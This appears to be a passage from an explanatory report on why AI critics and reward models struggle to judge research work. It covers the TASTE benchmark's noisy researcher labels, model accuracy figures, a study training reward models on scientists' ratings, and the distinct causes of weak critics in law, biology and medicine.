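Some work has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It shows how hard it is to get usable labels for such work, though it doesn't test whether models can find wrong steps, because they judge whole proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of others in only 53% of comparisons, and chance would give 50%. After the discussion, agreement was 68% in comparisons where the researcher felt strongly confident, but there were only 65 of these among the 353 comparisons.

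If one proposal really is better and researchers make independent random mistakes, these agreement rates imply a level of label noise. Two people who are each wrong 20% of the time agree in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases, so the filtered labels correspond to e = 0.2 and need 2.8 times as many examples as perfect ones. Agreement of 53% implies an e of about 0.38 and about 17 times as many examples, but it is so close to chance that the true multiple could be far higher.

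For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points. This produced 92 pairs, and they estimate that researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, reached 60%, and most of the others were no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, but of the five models tested at different effort levels, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing pairs and at scoring proposals one at a time.

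Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its set question, but the models often did so anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs that answered the same question. A critic trained on Fable 5's verdicts would learn this bias too.

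The human labels are also open to dispute. Researchers had about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Models can still learn something from expert preferences. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on pairs rated by the same scientist. In biology, the trained model predicted which of the two the scientist had rated higher in 69% of cases for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55%. The trained models also matched the scientists' ratings more often than other scientists did.

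### Three separate causes

A critic may be weak in a new field because nobody has an answer key, because an answer that matches the key can still come from wrong steps, or because the critic doesn't know the field well enough. Each cause needs a different remedy.

Research proposals have no answer key, so developers depend on people or other models to judge them. The most useful improvement is to get labellers to agree more often.

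Multiple-choice law questions have a reliable answer key, but a right answer is weak evidence that the argument for it is sound. Passing weak tests is similarly poor evidence that a program is correct. In such cases it helps to label the steps themselves, or to use questions whose answers are hard to guess. Zeng and colleagues' results fit this, because their math-trained Llama PRM improved most in law after further training on labelled steps. Since new labels produced the improvement, a lack of knowledge can't have been the main obstacle there.

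In biology and medicine, even perfect labels may not be enough to train a good critic. From a label, the critic can learn that the claim about biotin is wrong, but not which vitamins other reactions need. It has to get that knowledge from earlier training or from a source it can look up.

Label noise can directly explain weakness only in critics trained on noisy labels. The prompted critics in LSR-Ben are general models that may never have been trained to mark steps. Their low scores in biology are therefore probably due more to missing knowledge, or difficulty applying it, than to bad step labels.
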